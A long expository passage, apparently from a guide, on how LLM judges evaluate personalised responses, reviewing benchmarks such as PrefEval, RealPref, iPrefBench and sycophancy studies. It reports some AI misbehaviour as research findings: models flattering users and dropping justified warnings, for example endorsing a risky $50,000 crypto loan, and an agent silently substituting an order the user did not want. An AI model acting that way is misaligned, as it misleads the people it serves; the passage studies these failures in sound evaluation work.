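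The budgie falls into the third case. An inconsistency violation requires a "yes" to both violation and acknowledgement, but on a literal reading, acknowledging the user's real preference rules out a "yes" to violation, so this error could never occur. The parakeet isn't affected, because "since you love birds" acknowledges a preference the user doesn't have.

Zhao and colleagues report inconsistency violations, so Claude 3 Sonnet must have ignored the literal wording at least some of the time. A judge that followed the wording more closely would pass these responses, and the model under test would get a higher score for mentioning a preference just before breaking it. This matters when an evaluator replaces the judge with a newer one, since the two may interpret the same sentence differently.

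The rule for the second case is also too lenient for some preferences. One PrefEval user has a severe peanut allergy and asks for authentic Thai restaurants. A response could recommend a place known for its peanut sauces, mention the allergy and suggest asking the kitchen to leave the peanuts out. This isn't a violation under the prompt. The rule would be reasonable for a user who merely dislikes peanuts.

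A clearer prompt would separate these cases:

> Does the response recommend anything that the user's preference rules out? Answer "yes" if it does, even if the response mentions the preference. Answer "no" if it names such an item only to advise against it. Answer "conditional" if it recommends an option that might conflict with the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict.

The evaluator can then accept conditional recommendations for tastes and reject them for allergies.

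Another weakness is that the judge may lack the facts needed to determine whether a recommendation breaks the preference. It needs a makeup primer's ingredients if the user avoids silicone, or the number of stories in a hotel if the user wants no more than three. This is closer to judging without a reference than to answer matching, and a judge without the facts will probably accept the recommendation. PrefEval's data include an explanation of the likely conflict for each question, such as the fact that many primers contain silicone, but the violation prompt has no place for it. Adding the explanation would be easy, but the judge also needs a way to look up facts about named products and places.

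### How often PrefEval's judge agreed with people

Zhao and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen evaluations by hand and found errors in 10 of them (5%). That result is consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 9%.

The paper's appendix describes a larger comparison with human annotators, which used 100 evaluations for each of three ways a user can express a preference. The user may state it explicitly, reveal it by choosing among options, or mention it briefly in a longer conversation about something else. The table gives the share of verdicts on which Claude 3 Sonnet and the annotators agreed.

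| Check | Stated explicitly | Revealed by a choice | Mentioned in passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 92% | 86% | 95% |
| Acknowledgement | 88% | 90% | 97% |
| Misstatement | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Pass or fail | 97% | 92% | 96% |

Agreement was higher on the final verdict than on some of the checks behind it. This is possible because a mistake about whether the response acknowledged the user's preference changes the type of error but not whether the response passes. PrefEval's scores are therefore somewhat more reliable than its breakdown of errors.

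Agreement was lowest for violations of preferences revealed by a choice, where the judge and the annotators disagreed on 14 of 100 responses. All the figures are raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. Each column covers 100 evaluations, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

### Describing the response the user would want

An evaluator can also describe a good response in advance and give the judge that description instead of the preference itself. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of chat assistants' long-term memory, does this for its preference questions. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the question, a description of what the user would and wouldn't want, and the response, and answers yes or no. For the pet question, the description might be: "The user would prefer a small mammal or another pet that suits an apartment. They would not want any kind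 of bird."

The person who writes the description has already worked out what the preference implies for this question, so the judge has less to infer. The description can also include things the user would welcome, which a check for violations doesn't cover. But like a reference answer, the description can be incomplete. If the writer didn't think of a gecko, a strict judge may reject that answer. *LongMemEval* reduces this risk by telling the judge that a response needn't cover every point, provided that it recalls and uses the user's information correctly. Under that wording, it's unclear whether the unexplained cat should pass, because nothing in the response shows that the model recalled anything.

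Wu and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time across the whole benchmark, but only 30 of its 500 questions are about preferences. Most of the others have short factual answers, which are easier to check.

### Separate scores for awareness and alignment

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two things that PrefEval's score combines. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scores each open-ended response from 1 to 5 on awareness (how far the response recognizes the preference), alignment (how well its content fits the preference), and answer quality (how useful it is).

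Under this scheme, the cat answer should score high on alignment and quality but low on awareness. The budgie answer should score high on awareness but low on alignment. A developer can tell from these scores that the first model may have matched the user's preference by chance, while the second recalled the preference but didn't follow it.

For the awareness scale, Guo and colleagues openly assume that a model that knows a preference will mention it. People often don't do this. A friend who knows about the phobia may just suggest a cat, and many users would find that more natural than a reminder of their fears. A low awareness score means only that the response didn't mention the preference. It seems best to report awareness separately from the other two scores, since a total would reward a model for mentioning preferences even when this helps nobody.

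RealPref also divides preferences into four types, and the criteria for alignment depend on the type. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Example | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | "I have a phobia of birds." | A bird |
| Exclusive | "I'd only ever keep a cat." | Any pet except a cat |
| Relative | "I prefer cats to dogs." | Putting a dog ahead of an equally suitable cat |
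| Positive | "I like cats." | Nothing |

The last row shows a limit of any test based on violations. Someone who likes cats may also be happy with a hamster, so no recommendation contradicts the preference, and every helpful response would pass PrefEval's checks. To test a positive preference, the judge must assess whether the response makes good use of it. A scale suits that question better than a yes/no verdict.

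As with reference answers, each score on the scale needs a short written description.

Both benchmarks also include multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. In PrefEval, the model under test chooses from four options, only one of which fits the preference. Across models, prompting methods and conversation lengths, the results correlated at 0.73 with those for written responses. That is high enough for a quick comparison, although models generally scored higher on multiple choice.

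Guo and colleagues suspect that models can often find the right option without knowing the preference. If the options are a cockatiel, a parakeet, a canary and a cat, the cat stands out. This is hard to avoid with negative preferences, because the three wrong options all share the feature that the user dislikes. So they also showed models one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user. Scores were then usually much closer to chance.

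### Comparing two responses

A developer may need to know which of two responses suits a user better, for example when training a reward model to prefer it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models and judges can tell, using questions from an existing dataset that lists the aspects each user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash saw this list and wrote two responses to each question, one that had to cover the aspects and one that had to avoid them. A reward model or judge is correct if it prefers the response that covers them.

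Five human annotators divided the 5,660 responses among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5. A sixth person made the final quality check. Responses that the annotators criticized went back for rewriting, which affected 156 of the 2,830 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table shows the range of average scores across three subject areas.

| Scale | Response written to cover the aspects | Response written to avoid them |
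|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| The user's aspects | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The preferred responses scored more than three points higher on the user's aspects, so Ma, Gao and colleagues are roughly right to conclude that the responses differ only in how well they meet the user's needs. But the preferred responses also scored higher on every general scale, by 0.4 to 0.7 points for helpfulness. A judge could therefore pick the right response fairly often without considering the user.

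The main results suggest that a judge can often pick the response a user would prefer without knowing anything about that user. By default, the judges and reward models saw only the question and the responses. Gemini 3 Flash still chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% to 71% for GPT-5.1. Guessing would give 50%. Ma, Gao and colleagues attribute these results to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general.

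These figures measure how well general quality predicts a particular user's needs, not how accurate a judge is when given that user's preferences. The human scores don't measure that accuracy either, because they are ratings of the responses, not of a judge's verdicts. Each annotator scored a different part of the data, so the scores also can't show how often two people would agree.

Comparing two responses can reveal small differences between them even when both would pass a yes/no test. It can't show whether either is acceptable, because the judge has to choose one even if both violate the user's preferences. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model violates preferences needs a separate verdict on each response.

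### Criteria for agents that act for the user

An agent can do what a user asked and still get the details wrong. In one *iPrefBench* task (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a table at a nice Japanese restaurant the next evening. The agent booked one for two people at 7:00 pm, but the user wanted a table for three at 7:30 pm. The user's past bookings also showed a preference for bar seating, which the agent never considered.

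The benchmark has 130 such tasks on a simulated phone, all for the same invented user, whose history has 3,051 events. Each task has separate criteria for action and personalization. An action criterion might require a confirmed booking, whoever the user is. A personalization criterion covers one choice that depends on the user, such as the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the agent's actions, screenshots, the user's profile and the details the user had in mind, and marks each criterion as met or not.

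Claude Opus 5, the best agent tested, met 91.6% of the action criteria but only 69.4% of the personalization criteria, a gap that a single combined score would not show. It met every criterion in only 47.7% of tasks.

Ning and colleagues also label each personalization criterion by where the agent could have found the answer. The agent could infer the bar seating from the user's history but had to ask for the number of guests. Where possible, they chose values that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent that accepted the defaults would fail. This serves the same purpose as PrefEval's choice of questions that generic answers get wrong.

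A second judging prompt checks whether the agent asked the right questions. It splits the agent's messages into individual requests for information and matches each to the list of details that only the user could supply. If E is the number of those details the agent asked for, U is the number it needed, and Q is the number of requests it made, then

recall = E / U

precision = E / Q

For the dinner booking, the agent needed the time and the number of guests. If it asked for the time twice and also asked which cuisine the user wanted, then E = 1, U = 2 and Q = 3. Recall is 50% and precision is 33%. (Ning and colleagues add up the counts over all tasks before dividing.)

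Evaluators need to measure both precision and recall because an agent can easily improve one while making the other worse. When Ning and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to ask about anything unclear before starting, its recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its task success from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. A score for task success alone would not have shown this increase in unnecessary requests.

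Two people checked the judge on 100 of the agents' attempts, with 50 each.

| What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent met each criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Whether the whole task succeeded | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Which necessary details the agent asked for | 95.2% | 0.90 |
| How many unnecessary requests it made | 93.9% | 0.82 |

A different judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same verdict on 95.9% of criteria. Agreement is probably this high because most of the criteria have definite answers. Checking whether a booking is for three people at 7:30 is close to ordinary answer matching, and the judge's instructions are to apply each criterion exactly as written. These figures don't show that a judge would do as well at deciding whether a restaurant is "somewhere nice".

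### Which design to use

The designs detect different problems, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

| Design | What the judge compares with the response | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | The preference, through four yes/no checks | Recommendations the preference rules out, and the likely reason for them | Positive preferences, and passes by luck |
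| *LongMemEval* | A description of a good response | Failure to use what the user would welcome | Good responses the writer didn't foresee |
| RealPref | The preference, on three 1–5 scales | Partial alignment, and the difference between mentioning a preference and respecting it | Preferences the model used without mentioning |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Another response to the same question | Small differences between two good responses | Cases where both responses are unacceptable |
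| iPrefBench | A list of required actions and choices | Wrong details in completed tasks, and missing or needless questions | Anything not on the list |

For a chatbot that gives recommendations, PrefEval's violation and helpfulness checks are a good starting point, with the clearer wording suggested above and a note on likely conflicts. If users mostly say what they like, a description of a good response would work better. An evaluator can also combine two designs, for example by checking for violations first and scoring only the responses that pass.

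None of these checks should replace a test of factual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' helpfulness check tests whether the suggestions are relevant, and a relevant suggestion can still be false. Adding preferences can also make a model less accurate. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness* (2025) tested models on questions with and without user preferences. With a preference added, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the strongest models in the study, gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without one, and some smaller models did so on more than 20%. If part of a question has a factual answer, the evaluator should grade that part against a reference answer in a separate call.

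### Preferences that the user never stated

People often reveal a preference without stating it, which makes it harder to decide what the judge should enforce. In one PrefEval conversation, an assistant suggests four places for lunch. The user picks a salad bar with many gluten-free choices and says that the others, which serve panini, pasta and burgers, "don't work for me". Zhao and colleagues wrote this conversation to express a severe gluten intolerance, but someone trying to eat less bread and pasta might have said the same.

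If the judge receives "severe gluten intolerance" as the preference, it will grade the model against something the user never said. A model that reasonably inferred the user wanted a light lunch could then fail for recommending a soup thickened with flour. The judge should instead receive the user's words and the narrowest preference they support, such as "prefers the salad bar to bread, pasta or burgers".

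Ning and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a preference as inferable only if the user's history contains an explicit fact or a dominant pattern. When the evidence was weak or mixed, human reviewers changed the invented history until it supported a clear preference. An evaluator working with real conversations can't change the history, but can leave out doubtful cases or have two people check independently whether they draw the same conclusion.

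RealPref also tests whether models apply a preference to a new subject. For example, it is reasonable to guess that a user who wants cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products also wants eco-friendly cleaning supplies, but the user might care only about what touches their skin. A response that recommends ordinary detergent misses a chance to apply the preference more broadly but doesn't violate what the user stated, so its score belongs in a separate category.

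### Preferences that change or conflict

A judge also needs to know which preference is current. In one iPrefBench task, the user asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". This had long been a run, but the user had switched to cycling over the past month. The agent found the older pattern and recorded a run. A judge with an undated list of the user's activities might have accepted the run, because running was still on the list.

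Ning and colleagues include ten tasks in which the user's recent behavior departs from an older habit, and eleven in which the user's request overrides a habit. For example, a user who normally takes the cheapest ride may ask for a premium car for a special trip. The request should take priority, and a judge that enforced the old habit would penalize the agent for following it. Agents did worse on personalization in both groups than on the benchmark as a whole.

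In another 13 tasks, the user's preferred option isn't available. One user asked for a replacement for a cream-colored tumbler and would have accepted a black one. The agent ordered a pink one and didn't mention the change. To grade this, the judge needs to be given the substitutes the user would accept, since grading only on the preference for cream would rule out the black one too.

Zhao and colleagues tested direct conflicts by adding a statement that contradicted the original preference. The original preference always came later in the conversation, and the judge graded responses against it. Most of the models followed the original preference more often than when the added preference was on another subject. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a conflicting statement draws the model's attention to the topic.

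That doesn't show that models can tell which preference is current. The original preference was always the most recent, so a model that followed the last relevant statement would do well, and so might one that favored the original for some other reason. A better test would reverse the order in half the conversations and change the judge's standard to match.

The order in which a user states conflicting preferences doesn't always show which one applies. A user may ask for detailed summaries of papers one day and short ones the next, without saying whether the change is lasting. The best response may then be to ask. PrefEval's helpfulness check would fail a response that asks for more information without making any suggestions, whereas iPrefBench gives credit for a necessary question. An evaluator who includes unresolved conflicts should therefore tell the judge that a clarifying question is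 acceptable.

| Situation | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| The user stated the preference | The user's exact words and a note on what they rule out in this case |
| The user only implied it | The evidence and the narrowest preference that it supports |
| The preference changed | Both versions with their dates, and which one applies |
| The current request overrides it | The request, with a note that it takes priority |
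| The preferred option is unavailable | The substitutes the user would accept, or an instruction that the agent should stop |
| Two preferences conflict and neither clearly applies | Both preferences, with a note that asking the user is acceptable |

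## Where judges of personalised responses go wrong

A judge can reward the wrong response even when it has the right preference and clear instructions. A common mistake is to treat a response as personalised just because it mentions something about the user.

### Mentioning the user without helping

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested whether judges reward responses that mention a user's interests without tailoring the advice to them. For example, if a user interested in machine learning asks how to sleep better, a response could open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same advice anyone else would get.

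One study started with real conversations between people and a chatbot, and used a model to list each user's apparent attributes, such as an occupation or a taste. Three paid annotators decided which attributes mattered for a new prompt, and five models wrote responses using those attributes. The annotators then compared each response with a generic one, in random order. For each attribute, they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). The same five models also served as judges.

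In 1,101 ratings, the annotators found 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. Every model judge rated the personalized responses more favorably than the annotators did. The correlations in the table compare each judge's ranking of the responses with the annotators' average ratings.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
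| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the only judge from 2024, overrated personalization the most. Its correlation was still the highest by a small margin, though none of these correlations is strong.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 pick out the responses that explicitly named an attribute, and compared their average rating with that of the rest. The annotators' averages differed by only 0.03 points. Several of the open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) rated the responses that named an attribute higher, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.39 points lower. Claude's lower ratings are also an error, because naming an attribute made almost no difference to the annotators.

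Models that named attributes more often in their own responses also gave more credit, as judges, to responses that named them, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude named an attribute in only 5% of its responses and was the only judge that clearly penalised responses for doing so.

That correlation is based on only five models. With five, a value of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbors. Of the 120 possible orderings, 5 match at least this well, so the probability of such a match by chance is about 4%. It is about 8% if an equally strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding. The pattern is plausible, but confirming it would require more models.

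The rating gaps are also imperfect evidence because responses that name an attribute may differ from the others in many other ways. For a cleaner test, an evaluator can add one sentence naming the preference to an existing response and grade both versions. If the score rises, the judge is giving credit for the mention alone.

A judge that fails this test needs a question about content:

> Ignore any sentence that only mentions the user's preferences. Compare the response with the generic answer. Which recommendation, example or omission makes the response suit this user better? If there is none, answer "no improvement".

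The new wording may not be enough, so the evaluator should repeat the test with it. Training a judge on human ratings is less promising. Zhang and colleagues tried this with several small reward models, which reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators, about the same as GPT-5.4.

### Preferences with no bearing on the question

A user's vegan diet matters when they ask for a dinner recipe, but not when they ask for the definition of a technical term. A judge that scores every response on how well it reflects the user's profile may mark down a good definition for not reflecting the diet.

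Models tend to label too many preferences as relevant. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators and the five models 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a prompt, and asked whether the attribute should affect the response. Each annotator marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. In one pair, the prompt asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and the attribute was that the user is creative. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers tested separately, marked the attribute as relevant on the grounds that a creative person might appreciate more examples.

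The instructions may partly explain the problem. They defined an attribute as relevant if it would affect the response in any way, and one can imagine almost any attribute doing so.

Adding a second judge wouldn't expose the problem. The models' verdicts on relevance had an average kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.30 with the annotators, who reached 0.43 among themselves.

The robustness study mentioned earlier, in which preferences made models less accurate, includes a direct test of irrelevant preferences. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, used multiple-choice questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. They asked each question under four conditions:

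1. With no preference, to find out which questions the model can answer.
2. With a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise answers.
3. With irrelevant preferences from PrefEval, on subjects such as travel and shopping.
4. With relevant and irrelevant preferences together.

If a relevant preference is present, a response succeeds only if it is correct and follows the preference. If the preferences are all irrelevant, the response only has to be correct. The breakage rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly in the first condition but got wrong once it had a preference.

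The table gives this rate for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, with an ordinary prompt and with a two-step method. The first step is a call that answers the question without being given the preference, and the second is a call that edits the answer to suit the user.

| Preferences supplied | Ordinary prompt | Answer first, then adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Irrelevant | 5.5% | 1.2% |
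| Both | 6.9% | 1.2% |

Irrelevant preferences lowered scores about as much as relevant ones. Some of that drop may not reflect factual errors. Okite and colleagues noticed that models were less likely to state an option letter when they had a preference to follow, and the scoring program needed that letter. Almost any change to a prompt can also flip a few borderline answers, so a fair control would add a neutral sentence of similar length instead of a preference.

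Every model also followed a relevant preference less often when it was given alongside irrelevant ones than when it was given alone.

The same design can test a judge. The evaluator takes a response that the judge accepts, adds an irrelevant preference to the judge's prompt, and has the judge grade the response again. If the verdict changes, the judge has applied the irrelevant preference. The test should also include some relevant preferences that the response violates, since a judge that ignored every preference would otherwise get a perfect result.

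The best fix is to decide which preferences apply to each question before the judge sees any responses. A person can mark these once, and the judge then receives only those preferences. This also makes the verdicts easier to check, because a reader can see which preferences the judge was supposed to apply.

A trained classifier could mark which attributes are relevant when there are too many questions for a person to do it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one on their annotators' labels. Of the attributes it marked as relevant, 61% were relevant according to the annotators, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the classifier found only 61% of the relevant attributes, while Claude found 84%, and the test set covered just five prompts. Missing about two in five relevant attributes may be acceptable for matters of taste, but allergies and other safety constraints should go to the judge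 even if the classifier marks them as irrelevant.

### When a preference excuses an error

Some responses match the user's preferences but are wrong. Suppose a user who likes one-sentence answers asks how many moons Mars has, and the reference answer is two.

| Response | Agrees with the reference | Fits the preference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mars has two moons." | yes | yes |
| "Mars has one moon." | no | yes |
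| Three accurate paragraphs about Phobos and Deimos, the planet's two moons | yes | no |

A judge that gives one score for overall quality might give both the second and third responses 5 out of 10, which would not show that one misinforms the user and the other is only too long. A judge that checks only the preference would pass the wrong answer. In Okite and colleagues' tests, most models failed to follow a relevant preference in 10% of cases or fewer, which looks good, but Mistral 7B lost 26% of its correct answers.

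This is why the judge should check facts in a separate call that leaves out the user's preference, so that the preference can't become a reason to excuse an error. The response passes overall only if it passes both the factual check and the preference check.

Judging a personalised response is harder when the user wants agreement and no reference answer exists. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, dismisses a warning, and asks only for help finding a good interest rate. A response that praises the user's preparation and lists some lenders gives the user exactly what they asked for, but the researchers call it sycophantic because it abandons a justified warning under pressure.

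Agreeing with a user isn't always sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to measure only inappropriate agreement. Their judge first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the two labels, so the judge flags a response that endorses a false claim but not one that endorses a true one.

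Even with these rules, judges disagreed a good deal. Three models from 2025 and 2026 graded the same 28,402 responses with identical prompts.

| Judge | Responses flagged for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% |

Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly the same share of responses as sycophantic, but they disagreed on about a quarter of all responses. That works out to Gemini flagging only about three-fifths of the responses that Claude flagged.

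Some of the disagreement was probably about whether the users' claims were valid, since each judge had to decide this for itself, which is close to judging without a reference. For their own test questions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled the claims in advance and gave the judge those labels. This is a good fix when an evaluator has the resources to label the claims.

They also compared their judge with people on 299 responses and found much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.84. This was a favorable test, because the people were three of the researchers, who had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels. In all 24 cases where the judge disagreed with most of the researchers, it flagged a response they considered acceptable, so the rates it reports are probably somewhat high. Comparisons seem safer than rates, since all three judges rated the responses people preferred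 as slightly more agreeable, on average, than the ones they rejected.

The wording of a rubric can also encourage a judge to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favored responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong.

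The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 such rubrics, and separately with rubrics that favored the opposite of each value. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training with the first set and 36.9% after training with the second. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, a rubric that asks for a supportive response should say that correcting a mistake counts as support.

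Personalization can increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, the rate of such agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's background and personality, and measured tone separately from belief. Personalized responses were generally warmer and more deferential. But when users asked for personal advice, the models were also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, they were more open to the user's position. When users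 asked factual questions, personalization had no consistent effect.

The two studies may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each question to exploit something in the matching profile, while Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random. Kelley and Riedl also relied on a single judge from 2024, GPT-4o-mini. Their results on advice are still a useful warning. A judge that treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy would flag a kind response that firmly disagrees with the user. The judge's instructions should cover tone and agreement in separate questions.

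A preference can also conflict with something else the user wants. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios of this kind, including one in which a user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. A plan full of extreme workouts would satisfy the preference but could lead to injury. The judge can't resolve this conflict from the preference alone, so the evaluator also has to supply the goal and say which takes priority.

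### Annotators who aren't the user

Researchers usually validate a judge of personalization by comparing its scores with those of human raters. For example, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, gave a 2025 judge model each user's profile, had it score responses from 1 to 10, and reported that its scores were close to human ratings. Such agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough for a model and a person to apply them in the same way. It doesn't show that the users would be satisfied, unless the raters are the users.

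Other people are often unsure what a user would like. The three annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study rated responses on behalf of strangers, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.33. The researchers say the person receiving the response should ideally judge it.

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 90 Chinese-speaking users, many of them students, asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift, and rated 6,474 of its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested how well different methods predicted those ratings. All the judges used Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model.

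| Method | Rank correlation with the user's rating | F1 for finding replies that dissatisfied the user |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges with no information about the user | 0.11–0.16 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Reusing the user's ratings of similar past replies | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| A judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The judges with no information about the user did only a little better than chance. The best judge had a summary of how the same user had rated replies on other kinds of task, including what usually separated a 3 from a 4. Its scores were then adjusted to match the user's usual spread of ratings.

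Reusing old ratings did almost as well on correlation, which suggests that much of the improvement came from knowing whether a user rates generously or harshly. Knowing this does little to predict which of two replies the user would prefer. Reading the reply mattered more for identifying replies that disappointed the user, and the best judge had a clear lead on that task. Larger models did somewhat better on a subset of 20 users, but Wang and colleagues still recommend their method only for screening models before a study with real users.

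He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to predict individual evaluators' choices. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and either choose one or declare themselves neutral. The annotators weren't the original users either, but the researchers scored the judge against each annotator's own choice instead of a majority vote.

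Language model judges from 2024 and 2025 that had no information about a person matched that person's choice among three options 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness. Guessing would give 33%. The judges matched more often when they saw examples of the person's earlier choices, especially with a transcript of the person explaining them. The best setting for harmlessness reached 58.1%. Records of where people clicked and how long they spent reading generally made the predictions worse.

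Averaged over all settings, however, the personalized judge was no better than always guessing the person's most frequent choice. It had still learned something about individuals, because it matched about 36% of the choices in which a person disagreed with the majority. Always predicting the majority view would match none of them.

Arguably, none of this matters for hard constraints. If a user has a severe peanut allergy and a response recommends chicken in peanut sauce, anybody who knows the ingredients can see the problem. The user may even be a worse judge, since someone who doesn't know what is in the sauce could give the suggestion the highest rating. The same applies to a vegan who asks for recipes or a wheelchair user who needs a hotel without steps. For constraints like these, agreement between a judge and outside annotators is good evidence, as it was for the definite criteria in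 iPrefBench.

This argument applies mainly to violations of a user's constraints, because a restaurant can be safe for the user and still be one they would hate. It also assumes that the constraint is real, which is doubtful when a model has inferred it. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators doubted or rejected many of the attributes that a model had extracted from real conversations. The most common fault was overgeneralizing, such as deciding that a user is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Annotators could all agree that a response suits a learner of French even if the user has no interest in the language.

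An evaluator should therefore match the claim to the people who did the judging. If outside annotators confirmed the verdicts, the evaluator can report that "the response broke none of the user's stated constraints" but not that "users were satisfied". To support the second claim, the evaluator needs a sample of users who rate responses to their own questions. The evaluator should also ask them to explain some of their ratings, since explanations helped He and colleagues' judge more than any other information. The evaluator should then compare the judge's scores with each user's ratings separately, because a pooled figure can look good just because the judge can predict which users give high marks.

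## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting the score

An evaluator can have people grade a sample of the answers the judge graded, estimate how often the judge makes mistakes, and use those estimates to correct the judge's score.

### Labeling a sample

The sample should cover every model under test and every type of answer, and include both answers the judge accepted and answers it rejected. Drawing the same number of answers at random from each model usually achieves this.

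Some evaluators have people grade a larger share of the rejected answers because there are few of them, and then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and rejects 300, and people grade 100 from each group. They find that 98 of the accepted answers and 25 of the rejected ones are correct. Each accepted answer in the sample represents seven answers and each rejected one represents three, so the judge accepted an estimated 686 of 761 correct answers, or 90%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 98 of 123, or 80%.

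Two people should grade each answer independently. They need the question, the reference, the candidate answer and the judge's grading rules, but they shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which might influence them. They should grade by the reference and record any doubts about it separately. Otherwise, a mistake in the reference would look like a mistake by the judge. They can settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide. The evaluator should keep their original grades to measure how well the two people agreed.

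The evaluator then compares the settled labels with the judge's verdicts in a confusion table. This invented example has 200 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People say wrong | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Sensitivity is 108/120, or 90%, specificity is 76/80, or 95%, and kappa is 0.84.

The evaluator should make the same table for each model and answer type, because a good overall result can hide a weak subgroup. Small subgroups give rough estimates. With 30 correct answers, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Kappa can also fall in a subgroup just because most of the labels there are the same. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people who couldn't see the judge's scores rated whether pairs of records described the same thing. Their kappa was 0.90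 overall but 0.73 on the matching pairs, nearly all of which deserved a high score.

If the judge's errors suggest a better prompt, the evaluator should revise the prompt using one part of the sample and measure the judge's errors on another. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, used 21 human-labeled examples to choose a judge and prompt, and 86 others to test them. It also dropped two labels on which the judge agreed poorly with the human labelers.

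A small change to the judge's prompt can improve its agreement with people. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false acceptance rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that told it to be more conservative raised its agreement with the human majority from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59.

### Comparing the judge with another person

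A kappa of 0.70 may be excellent where people often disagree and poor where they rarely do, so the judge's kappa should appear next to the kappa between people on the same answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both for a judge that checks chatbot responses for undesirable behavior. The judge's kappa with six annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76.

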